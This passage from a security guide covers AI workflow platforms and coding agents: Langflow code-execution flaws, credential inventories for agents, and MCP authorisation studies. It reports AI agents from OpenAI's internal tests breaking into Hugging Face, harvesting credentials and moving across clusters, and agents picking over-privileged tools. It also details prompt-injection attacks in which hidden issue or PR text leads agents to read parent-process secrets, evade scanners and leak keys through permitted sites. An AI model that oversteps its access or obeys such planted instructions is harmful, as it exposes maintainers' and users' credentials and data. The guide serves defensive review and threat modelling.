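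Sysdig says that no public exploit existed and that attackers worked from the advisory's description. This seems to understate the help they had, because OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified eleven minutes after publication, contains a complete working demonstration. Either way, a team that patches once a week would have been too late. Sysdig doesn't say how many real organisations lost keys, and decoys can't show this.

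On 25 March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. NVD lists 8 April as the deadline for action. Operators could not comply by upgrading to a stable release, because none contained the fix.

Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed it as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested the release for the software company JFrog and found that the published exploit still worked. The maintainers confirmed that the real fix would come in 1.9.0 and corrected the advisory. According to Penligent, 1.9.0 reached PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, on 14 April, six days after CISA's deadline.

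Until then, operators could install a development build, which Engelberg and Ouzan had tested successfully, or follow Sysdig's advice to block the endpoint or disable public flows. CISA's instruction also allowed operators to stop using the product. Before the maintainers corrected the advisory, an inventory that recorded only version numbers would have listed 1.8.2 as safe, but testing the endpoint from outside would have shown that it was still vulnerable.

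Later versions needed more fixes to the same feature. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), published in June, again describes outsiders supplying Python code through the public endpoint and lists 1.9.2 as the fixed version.

### A validator that ran the code it was checking

The validation endpoint lets a user test code before adding it to a flow. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Trend Micro reported through its Zero Day Initiative that outsiders could use this endpoint to run code as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. The programme asked for updates in September and for a fix in October. On 9 January 2026, it disclosed the still unfixed flaw, CVE-2026-0768, in *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and advised users to restrict access to Langflow.

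MITRE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), the official record, includes a CISA assessment from 24 January that found no exploitation. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, dates the first sighting to 29 August, more than seven months after publication.

VulnCheck then saw over 50 attempts on its decoys in one morning (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*). The attackers looked for keys to OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, Langflow's secret key, and ways to log in to the server remotely. The count had passed 360 by the time SecurityWeek published *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for this flaw. The contrast with CVE-2026-33017 suggests that teams should not take a few quiet months as a sign that an exposed path is safe.

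CVE-2026-0770, a closely related flaw in the same endpoint, shows how a check can run code. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* explains that the validator executed each function definition to see whether it caused an error. Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, including default values for the function's inputs, so code placed there runs even if nobody calls the function. In version 1.10.1, Langflow changed the validator to compile the code, which finds syntax errors, without executing it. The developers also added an automated test that fails if validation runs default values again.

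This repair probably closes CVE-2026-0768 as well, but Zero Day Initiative's advisory doesn't list a fixed version. Paganini and SecurityWeek both say all versions up to 1.4.2 are affected. GCVE's record lists only 1.4.2, which may just be the version the researchers tested. Since Resecurity reports the related flaw in versions up to 1.7.3, treating 1.5 or 1.6 as safe would be unwise.

| Flaw | How an outsider's code ran | Affected versions | In CISA's catalogue |
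|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | The server built a flow that the caller supplied | Up to 1.8.2; fixed in 1.9.0 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | The validator executed function definitions | Up to 1.7.3; fixed in 1.10.1 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | An authentication bypass led to a flaw that ran code | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | The validator executed submitted code | 1.4.2, possibly others; the advisory names no fix | Not there on 29 August 2026 |

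The security company Field Effect describes the third of these as a direct path from network access to control of the server. None of the fixed versions in the table is recent enough to rely on now. A later IBM bulletin lists further flaws in every version up to 1.11.1, though attackers need an account to exploit them.

Flowise, a competing builder, had a vulnerability (CVE-2025-59528) in the node that connects a flow to an MCP server. The user enters the connection settings as text, and the node evaluated this text as JavaScript to turn it into structured data. Anyone who could submit settings could therefore run code with the server's privileges. Because the node only needed to read settings, a parser that treats them purely as data eliminates this vulnerability. Langflow, by contrast, has to execute Python because custom nodes are part of the product, so its developers must keep deciding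 whose code to accept.

### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face through the automatic processing that its servers run on the datasets it hosts. They exploited a data pipeline, a series of programs that take in files, convert them and pass them on. The pipeline was not an agent, and the attackers did not have to manipulate a model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset used two paths to execute code. One was a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset. Such loaders exist because datasets come in many formats, and a publisher's script can tell the platform how to read an unusual one. The other was a template injection in a dataset's configuration. A template is text with placeholders that software fills in. Some template systems evaluate any expression in a placeholder,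 so an outsider who can write the template can run code through a settings file.

Both paths let the attackers run code on a worker, a machine that processes datasets. From there, they gained control of the underlying system, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters (groups of machines managed together), and moved into several other internal clusters over a weekend. The disclosure does not explain how they got from the worker to the underlying system. But the credentials clearly gave them access well beyond dataset processing, which turned a flaw in one pipeline into a wider intrusion.

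The attackers were the AI agents from OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its account, but it could tell from the behaviour that an automated agent system had carried out many thousands of actions across short-lived sandboxes.

Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. On 16 July, it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer or partner data.

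It closed both execution paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Closing the two paths alone would have stopped the same dataset from working again, but it would not have removed attackers who already held keys to other clusters.

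During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials in-house. It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

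The case shows that a dataset and its configuration belong on an inventory's list of inputs that can carry code. The attachment loader in the invented triage workflow is a smaller example.

### Whether these are just ordinary software flaws

A security engineer could fairly object that very little of this has to do with AI. Developers have been warned for decades about running untrusted input as code, trusting file names and shipping fixed passwords. CVE-2026-33017, CVE-2026-0768 and the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on a language model misbehaving, and the fixes were conventional. Build servers have also put users' code next to valuable keys for years. One of the two attackers that Reiter and colleagues followed was using Langflow servers to mine cryptocurrency, which almost any computer can do.

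The objection is right about the flaws, and a team that ignored it might neglect the most useful measures, patching quickly and taking the servers off the public internet. Still, AI infrastructure increases the risk, because young products with built-in code execution tend to hold keys to many services and often have no clear owner. The increase from one exploited Langflow flaw to twelve is consistent with this, although some of it may come from closer monitoring, since VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys only in 2026.

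Workflow servers can also run code written by a model, which ordinary web software does not do. Miggo, a security company, describes a Langflow node that answers questions about a spreadsheet. The node gives the model a Python interpreter, and the model answers by writing code, which the server runs. Langflow's developers had fixed the option that permits this to "on". Someone who can only type a question can therefore steer the model into writing harmful code. Removing the optional field in March 2026 does not prevent this, because the flow still comes from the database and the visitor sends only ordinary text.

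Langflow later tried to keep such nodes out of public flows by checking each flow against a list of forbidden nodes. In July 2026, IBM disclosed that the list had missed several nodes that let an agent execute code, including the spreadsheet node, and that outsiders could again run code through the public endpoint. Version 1.10.2 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-13448. A list of permitted nodes would be safer, since a new node would stay blocked until someone reviewed it.

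When a model writes the code, the inventory has to list everyone whose text the model reads among those who control the input. For the spreadsheet node, that means the visitor who asks the question and whoever filled in the cells.

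## Listing the access each agent has been given

What an outsider's code could do once it starts depends on the credentials within its reach, so the team needs a list of those as well as a list of execution paths. The list should cover what *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls effective authority, meaning every operation an agent can bring about on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach. A team that lists only the keys it meant to give the agent will miss part of this authority, and perhaps most of it.

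### Where to find the credentials

The easiest credentials to find are the ones somebody issued to the agent on purpose. Most services have an administration page that lists active keys, tokens and connected applications, and the automation platform has its own store of secrets. These pages are a better starting point than the agent's setup notes because they also show keys that everyone has forgotten.

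An agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can use whatever that account can. Typical examples in *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) include an SSH key for logging in to servers and code hosts, a GitHub personal access token, a saved cloud login, and a package-registry token in a settings file. The developer may never have decided to give the agent any of these.

Next, the reviewer should list the names of the agent's environment variables, without copying their values, and run a secret scanner over every file the agent's account can read. Configuration files for MCP servers deserve particular attention. Ganesan cites a survey in which GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

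Platforms also put credentials in the environment. GitHub Codespaces, which provides cloud coding environments, supplies a repository token called GITHUB_TOKEN. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that the security company Orca found a way to steal it. When a developer opened a codespace from a GitHub issue, Copilot received the issue's text as a prompt. Hidden instructions in that text could lead Copilot to read an internal file and send the token to an attacker, who could then take over the repository. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. A developer listing credentials from memory could easily have left this token out because they never created it.

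Tools hold their own credentials, which the agent can use without seeing them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains why MCP servers often hold long-term keys. The protocol has included OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue short-lived tokens with limited scope, since March 2025. But not every service supports OAuth, so many MCP tools take an API key from the user instead. Model gateways, which pass requests on to model providers, also hold keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers exploiting gateways built with LiteLLM and harvesting credentials from exposed AI systems.

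An administrator can attach a role to a machine rented from a cloud provider, and programs running on the machine can then request temporary credentials for that role. Nobody has to store these credentials on the machine, so searching its files and variables won't reveal the access. The reviewer has to look up the machine's role in the cloud account.

### What to record about each one

For each credential, the team should record its owner, scope and lifetime, who can use it, and how to revoke it. The list should leave out the secrets themselves, because they would make it a prime target for attackers.

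The owner should be a named person who can say whether the agent still needs the credential. The team should note when the credential expires and whether a program can renew it by itself. They should also record who is authorized to revoke it and what else will stop working if they do.

An access list can easily understate an agent's scope. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, using an older type of personal access token with the "repo" scope. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools there. A reviewer would learn very little of this from the entry "GitHub token, repo scope", even though the entry is accurate.

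The question of who can invoke a credential covers more than who can read it. A stranger who steers the triage agent into searching old issues is using the search server's key, even though the stranger never sees it. Suppose the open-source team from the earlier example completes its list:

| Credential | Owner | Scope | Lifetime | Who can invoke it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | The maintainer who pays the bill | Model requests charged to the team | No expiry | The harness and any code on the runner | Delete it in the provider's console |
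| Repository token | The maintainer in charge of the workflow | Labels, replies and code changes in one repository | Until the job ends | Anyone who opens an issue, by steering the agent; any code on the runner | End the job and remove the workflow's write permission |
| Package-publishing key | Nobody the team can identify | Uploading new versions of the library | No expiry | Anyone who opens an issue, by steering the agent; any code on the runner | Delete it at the registry, after checking whether a release job still uses it |
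| Issue-search server's key | The maintainer who installed the server | Reading issues in all the team's repositories, including private ones | One year | Anyone who opens an issue, through the search tool; any code on the runner | Delete it in that maintainer's GitHub settings |

The team also checks for a cloud role and finds none. Recording this means nobody has to check again next month. The team didn't expect the search server's key to cover private repositories, but the maintainer who installed the server used a token that does, although triage only needs the public one.

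### What a popular set of figures measured

Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by Astrix, which sells credential management for agents.

Skverer's team collected 5,205 repositories through GitHub's search, favouring those with many stars. It downloaded each one's README file, in which a project describes itself, and had a language model classify the contents. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600 that were.

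The language model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. If all of them used OAuth, its share would rise to about 35%, still well below the 53% with static credentials. The missing answers therefore don't change the main finding, but labeling errors could, and Skverer reports no manual check of the model's labels. He also calls the static credentials long-lived and rarely rotated (replaced). That is plausible, but a README can't show how often anyone replaces a key.

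Skverer found that 79% of the servers that use API keys take them from environment variables. This figure is rough because the model did poorly on detailed questions about storage, but it suggests that a reviewer who finds an MCP server should check its environment variables first.

### Whose name the agent acts under

A team can give an agent access in four main ways, and the choice affects how much the agent can access, whose identity appears in the logs, and what stops working when someone revokes the access.

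The easiest setup is to let the agent use the user's own token. The service then treats the agent as the user, so nobody can tell from the service's side which of the two acted. Ganesan counts this confusion among the recurring failures in incidents involving agents. A second token made only for the agent helps somewhat, because the user can limit its permissions and revoke it without losing their own access, but the service will usually still record the user's name.

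Several programs use a shared service account, and no particular person owns it. Its permissions tend to accumulate because teams add permissions for each new workflow, and removing any might break another workflow. After an incident, the team has to use other records to work out which program used the account.

Giving each agent its own identity avoids much of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite Microsoft's guidance, which recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope. But the agent may have more access than the person asking. If an agent can read salary records and any employee can give it tasks, it becomes a confused deputy unless something also checks the employee's rights.

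A separate identity also has its own secret, which somebody can leak. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an agentic hacking framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. The attackers' agents could use such a secret to act as the application inside the organisation that had authorised it, without needing an employee's password.

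The remaining option is a delegation that names both the user and the agent, which OAuth's token exchange can do in a single token. A service that checks both parties' permissions can refuse any action that either one isn't allowed to take. If it checks only the user's permissions, the agent can reach as much as it could with the user's own token, and the only improvement is that the logs can show the agent was acting for the user.

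| Arrangement | Reach | Attribution | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own token | Whatever the token permits, often everything the user can access | The user, whoever acted | Stops the agent and anything else that uses the token |
| Shared service account | The combined access of every workflow that uses it | The account, but neither the agent nor the person | Stops every workflow at once |
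| Separate agent identity | What the administrator grants that agent, whoever is asking | The agent, but not necessarily the person who asked | Stops one agent for all its users |
| Delegation naming both | What both may do, if the service checks both | The user and the agent | Can end one user's delegation to one agent, though tokens already issued may work until they expire |

The triage agent should have its own identity, because the people who open issues are strangers with no access to delegate. For an assistant that employees direct, a delegation that names both the employee and the agent is better where the service supports it. Many services don't, and a separate token with narrow permissions is then a reasonable substitute.

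### A reviewer's access in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code, running builds and keeping project documents. Microsoft's MCP server lets an agent work in Azure DevOps with all of a user's permissions. *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Manifold showed how someone with less access than the user could exploit this.

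A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description written by whoever proposes it. The description can contain a comment that the web page doesn't display, so the change looks ordinary to a human reviewer. But the MCP server passes the full description to the reviewer's agent, and instructions in the comment can redirect the agent.

Manifold's demonstration started with a contributor who had access to one project. The reviewer's agent read a hidden comment, started an automated job in another project, opened a confidential wiki page that the contributor could not read, and posted its contents on the pull request. The reviewer's permissions allowed every step. Manifold got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and with Claude Code, so the weakness isn't specific to one agent.

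Microsoft's server already used spotlighting, which labels outside text as data, on wiki pages and build logs but not on pull request descriptions. The Hacker News checked the source code on 21 July and found the gap still there, so users should check whether their version has closed it. Labelling the descriptions would make the attack harder, but it would still be possible.

The attack works only if the reviewer has more access than the contributor and the agent can run tools without asking for approval. Manifold tested the attack with automatic approval switched on. It considers the difference in access normal because reviewers are often senior to contributors.

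A separate identity limited to the project under review would have stopped the agent when it first tried to access another project. A delegation naming both the agent and the reviewer would have left a clearer record, but it would have stopped the agent only if the agent's own permissions were narrower than the reviewer's. If the agent used the reviewer's token, an investigator would probably see a senior colleague open a page they were entitled to read and then, unusually, publish it.

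### Tools that don't check who is calling

The Azure DevOps server at least acted for its current user, but many MCP servers don't establish who is calling them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion.

An agent can gain access it was never given without stealing credentials. Suppose a user authorises an MCP server to use a company database, and the server stores the authorisation so that the user needn't repeat the step. When another agent or script later calls the same server, the server uses the stored authorisation without checking who the caller is. The database can't detect the mistake because it receives only the server's identity. A server can prevent this by tying each authorisation to one caller and requiring a new one for a different caller, but Huang and colleagues found that few do.

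Researchers built a program that traces an MCP server's code from an incoming tool call to a sensitive operation and looks for an authorisation check between them. For some servers, the program also made calls to test whether they succeeded under an existing authorisation. It classed 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) as insecure, either because authorisation was missing or because the server stored an authorisation and reused it across calls. Among servers meant for developers, it classed 52% as insecure.

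The share of MCP servers that an outsider could take over may be lower than 46%, because the program judged only code, and the danger also depends on who can reach the server. If a harness starts a server on a laptop and nothing else can connect to it, reusing an authorisation may do no harm. In a preliminary study of 87 popular projects, Huang and colleagues found eight (9%) with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. That may be nearer to the share with severe consequences, although the sample is small and was chosen differently.

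For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from search engines that index internet-connected machines. They contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers reachable over the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% required a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

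Most of the unauthenticated servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

The 30% that used OAuth does not contradict Skverer's 8.5%, because the two studies measured different things. Skverer counted the credentials that servers present to the services behind them, whereas Zhou and colleagues recorded what a caller must present to the server. A server can hold a powerful key without requiring any credentials from callers, so the team needs to record both.

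Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over a user's account. These results may not apply to all OAuth servers because of how the 119 were selected. The researchers started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a new client program sign itself up without an administrator. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict corporate access controls.

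The researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic client registration, and 96.6% of them had flaws in it. The excluded corporate servers may well be better protected. Still, all 119 tested servers had at least one flaw, so the word "OAuth" in a team's inventory doesn't prove that a server checks its callers properly.

### Malware that called the victims' own agents

A coding agent can itself be a tool that any caller can use. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool. Ganesan, citing GitGuardian's analysis, reports that the malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. It also tried to search for secrets by calling the command-line programs of AI agents that the victims had already installed.

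The malware was already running on the machine, so it could have read the developer's files even if no agent had been installed. An agent gave it a flexible way to search them, paid for by the developer's own model subscription. The totals don't show how many of the credentials the agents found, and Ganesan attributes the root cause to tokens and keys that any local program could read.

For a laptop, the entry under "who can invoke it" should normally include every program that runs under the developer's account. This applies to both the agent's own login and the keys in the developer's files. After a theft like this one, a developer with a complete list could revoke the stolen credentials one by one without first having to reconstruct what had been on the machine.

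### How much of the access is surplus

Parkinson and colleagues state that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, a figure from *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022). The study covered ordinary automation and shows that teams were already giving automated jobs more access than they needed before coding agents became common in such workflows. It does not measure agents or GitHub today, and the percentage does not show how much surplus access each workflow had.

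Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2023 Microsoft report that found identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are still needed for emergencies or yearly jobs, but those can hardly explain most of the other 99%.

Agents may use access they don't need even when nobody is attacking them. In an experiment that Parkinson and colleagues describe, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

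A team can find access that an agent doesn't need by comparing each credential's recorded scope with the service's logs for a few ordinary weeks, then asking the owner about anything the agent never used. In the triage example, the logs would show no uploads with the publishing key and no code changes with the repository token. They would also show the search server reading private issues, because its search covers every repository its key can open. That access would look necessary from the logs alone, so the team also has to check what the task requires.

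## Tracing a path from an outsider's text to a credential

The open-source team now has two lists for its triage runner, one of execution paths and one of credentials. To find out what an outsider could do, the team has to combine the lists and trace paths from something an outsider can write to the misuse of a credential.

In *Comment and Control*, a study from May 2026, Neil Fendley, Zhengyu Liu and colleagues set out when such a path exists. They call a workflow hijackable if it meets three conditions:

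1. Text that an outsider controls becomes part of the agent's prompt.
2. A sensitive credential is accessible while the agent runs.
3. The agent can reach the credential and disclose it.

They also count an attack as successful if the agent changes protected data or sends requests to a connected service for the attacker. A team should therefore read the third condition as covering use as well as disclosure. An attack path requires all three conditions, so the team can block it by removing any one of them.

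### Joining the triage team's lists

The team has only four credentials, so it is quicker to start from those and work backwards. For each one, the team asks which execution paths can reach it, who controls the input to those paths, and how an attacker would benefit.

The publishing key meets all three conditions. Anyone who opens an issue can put text in the prompt, the agent's shell can read the key, and the agent replies on a public page that an attacker can read. The model API key also meets them, and it is harder to remove because the harness needs it for every query.

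The issue-search server's key gives an attacker a path to the team's private repositories, because a malicious issue could get the agent to search them and quote the results in its reply. With the repository token, the attacker can do harm by getting the agent to change code, which doesn't require receiving any data back.

The three conditions cover only attacks that go through the agent. An attacker can also use a malicious file to steal the publishing key through the attachment loader without involving the model, so the team has to trace that path separately.

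| Possible change | What it cuts | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Label the issue text as untrusted in the prompt | Nothing reliably | Word the text so that the model follows it anyway |
| Start the workflow only when a maintainer asks | The outsider's ability to start the agent | Hide instructions in an issue and wait for a maintainer |
| Remove the publishing key from the runner | Every path to that key, including the one through the loader | Misuse the other three credentials |
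| Limit the repository token to labels and replies | The path to code changes | Apply wrong labels and post misleading replies |
| Limit the search key to the public repository | The path to private issues | Search issues that anyone can already read |
| Replace the shell with a few narrow tools | The agent's direct route to the environment | Run code through the tests or the loader |
| Block network access except to GitHub and the model provider | Sending secrets straight to an attacker's server | Get the agent to post them in a reply |

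Removing a credential or narrowing its scope is the most reliable defense because it works whatever the model does. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* recommends assuming that prompt injection will succeed whenever an attacker controls the input. The reply is the hardest step to remove because the triage agent has to write somewhere public to do its job.

### How JAW searches for hijackable workflows

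Fendley and colleagues built a program called JAW that looks for these paths automatically. It runs three analyses before it attempts an attack.

The path-feasibility analysis checks whether an outsider's input can reach the agent. Workflows often impose conditions, such as requiring a comment to begin with a certain word. These conditions may be spread across the workflow file, shell scripts and code in other repositories. JAW combines them into one graph and follows each route from a triggering event to the agent. It then uses a constraint solver to determine whether an outsider can choose text that satisfies every condition along the route. It treats secrets and repository settings as fixed, since the outsider can't choose them. If a route depends on code that JAW can't interpret, JAW marks the route as unknown.

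For the prompt-provenance analysis, JAW runs the workflow with markers in the text fields that an outsider could fill in, and intercepts the request to the model. The intercepted request shows which fields reach the prompt, how the workflow altered them, and what warnings surround them.

The capability analysis tests the harness without relying on the model. JAW replaces the model's response with its own tool calls, which the harness handles as if the model had requested them. The results show which files, commands, network addresses and outside services the agent can actually reach, which may differ from what its settings suggest.

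JAW then has a language model write a hostile input and plan the tool calls the input should cause. It checks that the harness would permit those calls, then runs the whole workflow to see whether the agent makes them. If an attempt fails, JAW uses the point of failure to plan the next one.

The path-feasibility analysis takes 52 seconds per workflow on average. The other two analyses require running the workflow, which takes about eight minutes and costs $0.62 in model fees. Of the attack searches that follow, 90% finish within an hour, so attackers could easily do all of this too.

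### What the 4,174 findings represent

Fendley and colleagues applied JAW to 112,568 GitHub workflows from 55,684 repositories and to 9,154 n8n templates. They found 4,174 hijackable workflows and eight hijackable templates. On GitHub, the main consequence was credential theft. The n8n templates included a chatbot that let outsiders alter database queries and a bot that could run shell commands for anyone who messaged it.

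The GitHub figure comes to 3.7% of all the workflows examined, whether or not they call an agent. The researchers collected repositories that had at least one workflow and at least one commit in the year to March 2026, and many workflows in such repositories just compile code or run tests. The study doesn't report how many call an agent, so nobody can calculate the rate among agentic workflows from its published figures. If one in ten workflows called an agent, 37% of those would be hijackable, and if one in twenty did, 74% would be.

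Wiz found Anthropic's GitHub Action in more than 12,000 public workflows and Google's in more than 1,000, but those counts don't solve the problem because they weren't limited to this sample. The 3.7% may not hold for GitHub as a whole, which has far more active repositories than the study covered, and the study doesn't explain how the researchers chose theirs. The n8n sample is clearer because it includes every public template in n8n's gallery. But a template is only a starting point for a workflow, so a hijackable one may have many copies in use or none.

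The evidence for individual findings is stronger, because a finding counted as a new vulnerability only if an attack worked from start to finish. The researchers copied the repositories into private test repositories, added fake secrets and ran the workflows on their own machines. JAW then searched for those secrets in places an attacker could see, such as comments, commits and web requests, and decoded the text where necessary. A language model sometimes helped with the decoding, but only an exact match with a fake secret counted as a success.

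This makes it unlikely that JAW flagged a harmless workflow copy as leaking. But the researchers chose the secrets and permissions for each copy, and the original may hold less valuable credentials or have settings that block outsiders. JAW may also have missed hijackable workflows whose routes it marked as unknown.

A GitHub Action is a packaged step that many workflows can reuse. The 4,174 findings involve 15 widely used actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor. One flaw can account for many findings because it can affect every workflow that relies on the action, and the action's developer can sometimes fix all of those workflows at once. When the researchers wrote the paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations, and GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Snowflake had paid bounties.

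### A secret in the parent process

JAW extracted a credential from run-gemini-cli, Google's official action for running Gemini CLI in GitHub workflows, despite several defences. Maintainers use the action to triage issues and review code. The workflow put an outsider's comment in a separate section of the prompt, with a warning that the text was untrusted, and Gemini CLI added its own safety rules. The shell tool accepted only a short list of commands, such as those for reading and searching files. Commands that the agent ran received a copy of the environment with the credentials removed.

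But the credentials were still in the environment of the parent process that had started those commands. The parent was the agent program itself, which needs a key to query the model. Linux exposes information about running processes as files, and a program can often read the files of other processes under the same account. A command that was allowed to read files could therefore read the parent's credentials without breaking any rule on the list.

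The warning in the prompt depended on the model recognising a harmful request. JAW's input looked like an ordinary bug report and presented the harmful steps as routine diagnostics. The agent followed them and posted the result in a comment on the issue. Google acknowledged the vulnerability, fixed it and paid a bounty. A team can generally prevent this kind of theft by keeping the secret out of any process or file the agent's account can read.

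A smaller experiment suggests how much each defence slowed the attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Google workflow, JAW needed an average of 1.3 attempts to get past the warnings and the model's caution, and 6.0 when it also had to get past the harness restrictions. Two existing methods for attacking language models never got past those restrictions in that workflow or in a similar one for Qwen. So the restrictions stop some attackers, but not one who first finds out what the harness permits. The experiment covered only three workflows, with models that are now several releases old, and newer models may take more attempts to compromise.

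Other vendors have made the same mistake with a parent process. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes earlier research by Aonan Guan, who also worked on JAW, and others at Johns Hopkins University. GitHub's Copilot agent removed secrets from the environment of its commands, scanned its output for secrets, and ran behind a network firewall. Guan found the secrets in the parent process, encoded them so the scanner missed them, and got them out by having the agent push code to GitHub, which the firewall allowed. He obtained four credentials this way. GitHub first called the problem a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid a bounty.

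### Who starts the agent

Fendley and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect triggering. In direct triggering, an outsider's ordinary action starts the agent, as opening an issue does in the triage workflow. In indirect triggering, the outsider writes the text and someone with more authority, such as a maintainer, runs the agent on it.

Guan's attack on Copilot was indirect. The issue contained instructions in a hidden comment, and someone who didn't know about them assigned the issue to Copilot. An attacker can also change the text after a maintainer has looked at it.

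*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 test of a proprietary assistant with this design. When a developer tagged an issue, the assistant read it, located the bug and could propose a repair. An outsider could hide instructions in an empty link, which appeared as blank space on the page. Once a developer had tagged the issue, the assistant followed the instructions and ran code on its host machine. That machine could also reach cloud storage containing copies of other repositories that used the assistant, so one tag could expose unrelated projects.

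The assistant's developers had argued that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because people can't judge instructions they can't see. They had the assistant's source code and tested an isolated copy, so their work doesn't show that anyone attacked the real service. But they believe a determined outsider could have learned enough to attack it by using the assistant, which explained in its public comments why an attempt had failed. An attacker could practise on their own repository first.

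Requiring a maintainer to start the agent still helps because it limits how often an attacker can try and lets maintainers ignore issues that look suspicious. Maintainers would notice more if they saw the raw text the agent receives.

GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the Claude Code action didn't check whether a human user had triggered it, which an outsider could exploit to start the agent. A team that relies on a maintainer's approval should therefore test that requirement by trying to start its workflow from an account with no special permissions.

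### Novee's attacks on three vendors' own workflows

JAW searched many repositories with one method, while Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents for penetration testing, spent months on the workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run in their own repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that these workflows used the vendors' default configurations and that Meged presented the results in August. The vendors had fixed the flaws by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026).

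The three vendors' responses confirm that the flaws in their own workflows were real, but three vendors are too few to show how common such flaws are. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Whether an attack would work in those repositories depends on the agent's version, who can trigger the agent and which credentials it holds.

#### Claude Code

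Meged found three flaws in Claude Code, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The first was argument injection through a Git command that Claude Code had pre-approved. Trail of Bits had also found argument injection in other agents.

Anthropic then restricted the commands, but Claude Code still approved a long list of read-only commands automatically and confined only some of them to the project folder. Meged used one of the unconfined commands to read secrets elsewhere on the runner, and a reporting feature published the output. Anthropic had at first said that reading files in this way fell outside its threat model.

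After Anthropic closed that output channel, Meged used the agent's web tool. Claude Code could visit certain well-known sites without approval, including Hugging Face, where anyone can create repositories. The agent encoded the secret in its choice of repositories, which Hugging Face's public download counts revealed. Mynavi News gives this flaw's number as CVE-2026-54316 and notes that it isn't easy to exploit. Data can still leak through an approved site if outsiders can see which pages the agent requested.

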